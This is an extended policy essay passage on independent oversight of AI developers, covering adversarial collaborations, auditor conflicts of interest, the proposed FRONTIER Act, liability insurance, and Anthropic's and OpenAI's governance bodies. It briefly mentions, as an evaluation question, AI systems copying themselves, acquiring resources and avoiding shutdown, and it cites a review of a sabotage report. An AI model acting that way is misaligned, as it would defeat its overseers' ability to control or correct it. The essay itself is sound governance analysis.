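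The results for the third prediction counted against both theories. Tononi's theory required regions at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, but they didn't. The team also didn't find the link between front and back that Dehaene's theory predicted when they used the agreed measure, though they did find one with a measure they added later.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let each camp publish its own interpretation alongside theirs. That is a reasonable way to report mixed evidence, but it allowed everyone to continue as before. Kahneman, who mentored the project's leaders, had warned them that scientists' "IQ leaps 15 points" when they meet an inconvenient result.

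The team announced the results in New York in June 2023 with a chart that marked successful predictions in green and failures in red. Integrated information theory had slightly more green, and Boly told the audience that the results supported the theory's overall claim. She later suggested that the missing synchrony might be a sampling problem, which is plausible because only 12 electrodes lay in the relevant visual areas. Dehaene suggested that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered.

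Dehaene's side later argued, in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, that the experiment could not test the most central predictions of global neuronal workspace theory because everyone could see every image clearly. This objection came late, since Dehaene had already agreed to the design, though he had always preferred the project's other experiment, which compares images people notice with images they miss.

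The fiercest critic had not signed up to the test. Hakwan Lau, who champions a third theory, had attended the Seattle workshop, but the group couldn't find predictions that would separate his theory from Dehaene's, so it left his for another project. Lau then reviewed the results for Nature and doubted that the project tested the theories in a meaningful way, according to The New York Times (2025). In September 2023 he and 123 others signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

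Lau's side was partly right, since Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly and that they tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain. But Tononi and Dehaene had both accepted tests of those claims as fair. Their agreement did not bind Lau, and any deal between an AI developer and one group of critics would not bind other critics either.

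Quarrels as bitter as this one seem to be unusual. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and found that personal conflicts were generally minor. However, scholars who strongly dislike each other rarely start such a project. The two consciousness camps are still willing to work together. Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a long-standing colleague of Dehaene's, co-wrote Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

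### Forecasters and AI catastrophe

No experiment can show today whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute used forecasts instead. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) argued about threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

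In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller group of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, 11 of them worried and 11 sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The specialists spent a median of 31 hours reading and debating with a moderator's help, and the superforecasters spent a median of 80. The institute published the results in March 2024.

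At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried side still thought catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. Many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

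The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* helps explain why sceptics and their opponents disagreed about AI risk. Each side could describe the other's arguments, so the disagreement was not a misunderstanding. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically important work by 2100 at around 90%, but they differed over what would happen next. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to respond, and they wanted strong evidence before accepting an unprecedented outcome.

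The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, such as causing a population collapse or widespread misery, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore be about timing.

Twenty-two people are too few to represent either camp, and they gave these answers in 2023, when AI was far weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute also faces the usual objection about ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky used to run, supported its work, and the institute thanks him for comments on the report. Still, the result hardly looks rigged, since the study gave the sceptics a full hearing and didn't persuade them.

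Nobody appears to have published a comparable exercise on AI risk since. The institute's researchers published a journal article on the subject, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). *Why They Disagree*, a working paper, sorts the premises behind opposing views of AI risk, but it does so by analysing podcast interviews, not by having the opponents work together. Repeating the exercise with current models would be worthwhile.

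The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

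Even so, people who disagreed enormously about AI had found a narrow question that mattered to both sides and were willing to let an evaluator answer it. That was three years before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices and critics scrutinized METR's grants and friendships. If METR reported such a finding now, the 22 participants would have some reason to accept it because they helped choose the question, but the officials who distrust the AI safety movement had no part in that choice.

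## Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

In an adversarial collaboration, both sides accept the arbiter before the work begins. In most audits, however, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. Accountants work this way, as do many firms that certify food and timber. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

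### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has a lot of heavy industry and some of India's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court began requiring the plants with the greatest potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm. The firm was meant to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

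The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a government certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) records that regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one would have cost a typical textile plant around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

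Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly place about half of the 473 plants that needed a private auditor around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

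The colleges also checked some plants under the old rules and found that the auditors there were inventing numbers. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

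The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they had been unable to choose as clients, so an influx of honest firms into the new scheme cannot explain the result. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

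About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the regulator acted mainly against the worst violations. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them, so an AI auditor who reports to nobody with such powers should expect to have less effect.

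Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat visits together, and it had too few plants to test them separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If plants could still pick their auditors, audit firms would want a reputation for leniency even if the central fund paid them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up readings.

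The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the others. The timing suggests that the bonus caused the rise, though something else could have changed for those plants that January. The repeat visits may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker. When the colleges started checking plants under the old rules, auditors whose clients had just had a visit became more accurate.

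Repeat visits work well for checking measurements that two competent teams should agree on, such as the amount of smoke from a chimney or how often a model breaks into a computer. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other will say.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

Accountants at large firms seldom invent figures, but a conflict of interest can bias their judgment without their knowing. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). An auditor who depends on a client wants the client's accounts to be sound, and so looks harder for flaws in the evidence against them than in the evidence for them. Each small concession makes the next one easier, because objecting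 would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. The auditor sincerely believes the conclusion, so the threat of punishment for fraud has little effect.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that a business dealing with the company had. The first group was 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, although there was no real client or fee. Puig and Strezhnev later found much the same bias in arbitrators who had only read which side appointed them.

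Disclosing a conflict of interest may not prevent biased advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, who in some versions earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more than those who could hide it, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, so professional evaluators would probably behave better. Still, the finding is a reason to prefer METR's practice of bringing in a second reviewer over its practice of disclosing social ties.

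The same Gujarati firms became much more truthful once their pay no longer depended on the plant, which offers some hope despite the title of a 1997 article by Bazerman and two colleagues, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. Their earlier reports were mostly plain dishonesty, though, which is easier to deter than a sincere mistake. AI evaluators are more likely to make sincere mistakes, as the accountants do, because they often have to decide whether a risk is "very low" or a safeguard "adequate", and such vague words leave plenty of room for wishful thinking.

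### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay a bond, and the bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency whose monitoring team judged such securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side.

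In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop issuers from choosing which agency first rated their complex securities. Under an amendment by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker, a board made up mostly of investors would assign an agency to each security. Issuers could still buy extra ratings, but they could not avoid the assigned one. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

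The plan was dropped during negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study it first and allowed the Commission to decide that no such system was necessary. The Commission published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but it never set up the board, so issuers still choose who rates their securities.

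Moore and colleagues attribute failures like this one to voters, who want reform after a scandal but lose interest while the industry stays focused on the issue. Auditors had benefited from this a few years earlier. Three former chairmen of the Commission supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress left the idea out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The European Union adopted mandatory rotation in 2014, generally requiring companies to change auditors after ten years.

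### Private regulators with public licences

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to create a market for regulation. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes "regulatory markets" as a way to draw private investment into finding better ways to regulate AI. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would then license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would compete to develop tests for those outcomes and to check whether developers achieve them.

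Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that officials lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that companies lack the authority to decide which risks everyone else should bear. Under their proposal, licensed IVOs would supply the knowledge and elected governments would supply the authority. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model to legislators.

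Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours a voluntary version that he calls private governance. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer could choose to meet the standards of a licensed private body and in return gain protection from lawsuits when customers misused its models. This gives companies a reason to join without being forced to by a government, but victims would bear part of the loss if the private body's standards were too low.

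### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most ambitious IVO bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It provides for two kinds of auditor, with different rules for each.

A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a compliance auditor to check each year whether it followed its own published safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

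The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making sure a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". An IVO would therefore weigh benefits and dangers on behalf of the public.

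An under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license IVOs and could take advice from expert panels. The developer would choose among the licensed firms. The bill doesn't specify who pays an IVO, but a company that must "retain" a firm normally pays it. The ban on fees that depend on results applies to compliance auditors, while the under secretary would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

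Those rules would have to make IVOs report where their money comes from and ensure that they are independent of the AI industry. Reporting might reveal grants from funders linked to effective altruism, but the bill does not require independence from the AI safety movement. A licence would therefore do more to reassure critics worried about ties to industry than those worried about ties to the safety movement. Because the under secretary has discretion over licensing, an administration that distrusted METR, or found it inconvenient, might find reasons not to license it.

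In other respects the bill is stronger than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has agreed to:

- An IVO would report at least every six months, and the government would get each report at the same moment as the developer.
- The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff on request, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing.
- It could redact the public version only where reasonably necessary, for reasons such as trade secrets or security. If the federal or a participating state attorney general thought it had removed too much, the under secretary would review the redaction.
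- An IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be strict. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO could lose its licence but would not have to compensate anyone.

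LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. An earlier draft met resistance from industry, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that place new duties on developers in areas including auditing.

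### California, Connecticut and other states

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, was closer to Ball's idea. A private organisation accredited by the state attorney general would have set standards, and developers that met them would have gained protection from some lawsuits. The bill failed in 2026. Connecticut has gone further than any other state, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The state's new AI law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

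| | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | An under secretary of commerce | State attorney general | State consumer-protection department |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer, though the bill leaves payment unstated | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, the largest | No | No |
| What a developer gains | Compliance with the law | A shield against some lawsuits | Help in court |
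| Status | In a House committee | Failed in 2026 | Law since spring 2026 |

Other states are trying parts of the idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

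### Whether licensing is enough

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects that in all these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. An IVO that wanted more business would therefore have a reason not to be the strictest one available.

Supporters of IVOs answer that the licence prevents this. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* promises that an IVO will lose its licence if it loses its independence from the industry. Hadfield and Freedman consider the power to withdraw a licence the main difference between their proposal and self-regulation. This power is serious because an IVO with three or four possible clients could go out of business if it lost its licence.

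But the auditors in Gujarat had licences too. They sent in false reports even though they could lose their licences for it, because the regulator hardly looked at what they submitted. How well licensing works depends on how closely the regulator checks the reports. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the colleges' repeat visits. But it doesn't require that any fixed share of findings be reproduced, or that a different IVO do the work.

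Even with good checking, a licence sets only a minimum standard. If five IVOs met it, a developer could still hire the most lenient one, and the bill's rules for IVOs don't limit switching to another after a bad report. The under secretary could perhaps add such a limit by regulation.

The two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. Fathom itself had criticised an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire their own auditors, though partly because the government would not license them. It also reported favourably that Anthropic's policy framework included pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against shopping for lenient ones. It conceded that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory certification.

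### The insurance alternative

LawAI's essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would have to hold a policy that compensates victims if its models cause harm. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, which may look like the same conflict of interest, but an insurer that was lenient with a dangerous client would have to pay any resulting claims with its own capital.

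Insurers have improved safety before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, sent its own engineers to examine the boilers it covered. An essay on LawAI's blog gives two commercial reasons for insurers to reduce risk: they can win customers by offering cheaper policies, and once they have sold a policy, they save money on every accident they prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. The essay's author works for a start-up that insures AI, and so has an interest in the argument.

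Insurers would first need to know what the risk is. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers control them, or whether the promised controls exist. So insurers can't tell careful customers from reckless ones, or notice when a customer becomes careless after buying a policy. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

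CSIS, a Washington research institute, mainly discusses businesses that use AI. Insurers could inspect a handful of developers more easily, but they would have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Insurance policies designed for AI are still rare. Google has arranged cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, in Insurance Business, describes such deals as exceptions.

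Hadfield and Freedman add that an insurer cannot price a risk until the law settles who is liable for it. They see insurance as a complement to IVOs, since an insurer could charge a verified developer less. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that the government license IVOs and backstop the insurance market. This is a good argument against replacing auditors with insurance, but it doesn't answer LawAI's complaint about who hires the auditors. An obvious compromise would be for the insurer to choose the auditor, because the insurer would be the first to lose money if it relied on a flattering report.

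The size of the possible losses is a harder problem. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy that pays up to $1 billion. A disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. The insurer has reason to prevent ordinary and moderately large accidents, but no additional reason to prevent the catastrophes that worry many of the developers' critics. It also wouldn't pay anything after human extinction.

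Nuclear power has the same difficulty. American operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and the whole industry shares any cost above that, up to a limit in federal law. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which a government could require for a developer's licence. Investors would put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. That money would then be available to victims. Someone would still have to decide whether the disaster met the definition, so the problem of choosing an arbiter would remain.

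### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues accept that private firms will audit AI developers, and focus on showing readers how much confidence an audit justifies. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as an early goal for the leading developers.

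The third and fourth levels are not yet possible. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything important. METR said it could not do this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. Such a label would have been useful when news reports presented METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic simply as the finding of an independent group.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers. They also want an audit to expire when its assumptions stop being true, for example because the company has changed the model. Directors, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report even if the public saw a shortened one.

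They are vaguer about money, and their summary doesn't say which new way of paying auditors they prefer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* explains that the question is urgent because many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies whose products they test. METR and Transluce avoid this by refusing developers' money, but donors are unlikely to fund a whole industry of auditors. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that someone else controls, would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool.

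Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to inspect the work of accounting firms, but companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In 2023, after two decades of supervision, the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better.

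The board has had its own trouble with independence. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board's staff and used leaked lists of planned inspections to tidy up the audit files first. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Gujarat's repeat visits were useful partly because nobody knew where the next one would be. An AI inspectorate would have to guard its plans just as carefully, including from inspectors who hoped to work for an audit firm later.

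AI auditors still lack the basic institutions of accountancy. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because the field is so undeveloped. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI feels sorry for clients because they can't tell which firms can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN thinks a paid auditor will always look less than impartial, and wants accreditors to oversee auditors and make sure everyone follows the rules.

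In *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, recommends building such a profession through regular tests of auditors' competence and public registers of qualified people. Professional bodies should investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers and publish the outcome when they discipline someone. Members might also have to let their professional body see client information, because it could hardly check their work otherwise.

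These measures would help remove incompetent and dishonest auditors, but they would do little about a competent one who unknowingly favours a client. Partnership on AI's proposal to require auditors to carry professional indemnity insurance, once the insurance market is ready, does bear on that problem. This insurance pays when a client or someone else successfully sues an auditor for bad work. The FRONTIER Act's near-immunity would leave much less for such a policy to cover. The case for immunity is that a small IVO could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar catastrophe and might never enter the market. A cap on damages would also keep small firms in business, while still leaving a careless IVO with something to lose besides its licence.

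## Safety directors and trustees at Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor can report that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, but somebody else has to act on the report. A company's directors can, because they hire and fire the chief executive and can stop a product from going on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate body that chooses most or all of the company's directors and is meant to put the public's interest ahead of investors' profits.

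### How a director differs from an evaluator

Directors have a legal right to see the records they need for their work, and a majority of the board can tell management what to do. When Anthropic cancelled METR's check on how the company divides its computing power, METR could only say so publicly, whereas Anthropic's board could have ordered the check to continue.

Directors owe the company loyalty and care, and normally have to keep its secrets. A director who loses a vote on a dangerous release can stay and keep quiet, or resign. An evaluator has less power but can usually tell the public more.

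Courts do sometimes enforce directors' duties. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell killed three people. Four years later, in Marchand v. Barnhill, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors to go ahead because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. A shareholder had brought the suit, which the customers could not have done.

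Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, the public can't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2% of the company. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, if that is less than 2%. A well-funded critic of Anthropic could therefore now buy enough shares to sue, though courts rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

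### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company, and investors had no vote on its board. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

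People who worried about AI had hoped for a director like Toner. OpenAI (2021) described her appointment as an advance for safe and responsible AI, and Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI".

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. It warned Microsoft only minutes in advance, though Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

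Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. As a concession to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman had to give up their board seats while the law firm WilmerHale investigated. In March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. It found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Altman then rejoined the board.

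Toner gave a fuller explanation on a podcast two months later. She said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes and that directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. If the board had said this in November, some employees might have hesitated before signing the letter.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make people work for his replacement. A company that depends mainly on its staff and a partner's computers is hard to govern when both the staff and the partner object. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had good reason to think so, though a board that had prepared its case might have lasted longer.

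### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its five-seat Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's crisis. Anthropic says the trustees are independent and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They cannot own shares in the company.

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, that pays nothing but elects directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow over time. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees choose directors and give advice, but they have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who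 will really control Claude* (2026).

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Christiano; Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, who ran an American charity that housed effective altruist projects; and Neil "Buddy" Shah. A White House official looking for the influence of effective altruism could easily have found it in this group.

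Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic". Only Shah remains from the original group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat.

| Trustee | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | 2023 | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
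| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; once advised Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | June 2026 | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Harvard physicist; belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security |

These four would be much harder to dismiss as a lobby for effective altruism, and Bernanke knows better than most people what happens when supervisors miss a risk. But none of them built a career on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair.

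No critic of Anthropic had a formal say in choosing any of its trustees. The company's board picked the first trustees, much as Meta picked the Oversight Board's. Those trustees and their successors have chosen the later ones, consulting only Anthropic as far as outsiders know. The trustees could invite nominations from the public or from the company's critics and still make the final choice themselves.

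The trust has also been slow to use its power. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops counted seven seats on Anthropic's board (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, and Yasmin Razavi, who represents investors, held a third. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May.

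Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's appointees outnumbered the other directors for about a month. After that the board had three directors from each group, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Nobody has reported a disagreement between the two groups, but the trust could have restored its majority with one appointment and went at least four months without making one.

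### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 design included three ways to amend the trust, one of which let a large enough majority of shareholders act without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that argued for Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's and said the key difference was the investors' power to end the arrangement. Some such power is reasonable, because without it five people whom nobody else elected could run a huge company badly indefinitely. But it also means that investors could remove the trust that was supposed to restrain them.

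The October filing gave Anthropic's seven founders a majority of the votes on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A company they own holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of those votes. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

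Anthropic employees other than the founders get Class E stock, which carries a vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their board. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, and the founders would need their votes to overrule the trust.

This is better protection against outside investors than Anthropic had before. It is weaker protection against the people who run the company, who have a great deal of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the 20 November closing price given in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away even more without losing their say over the Class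 F share.

Outsiders also can't check the trust's rules in full. In October, loops complained that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. Publishing both would have little downside for Anthropic and would settle several arguments about how much power the trustees have.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares in the new company, OpenAI Group, and kept control of its board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the deal, since both supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for a set of conditions, which the California Attorney General (2025) put into a signed agreement and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes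 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
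- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one other member of the Foundation's board had to be someone who was not a director of the company.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any real weakening of its right to appoint directors.

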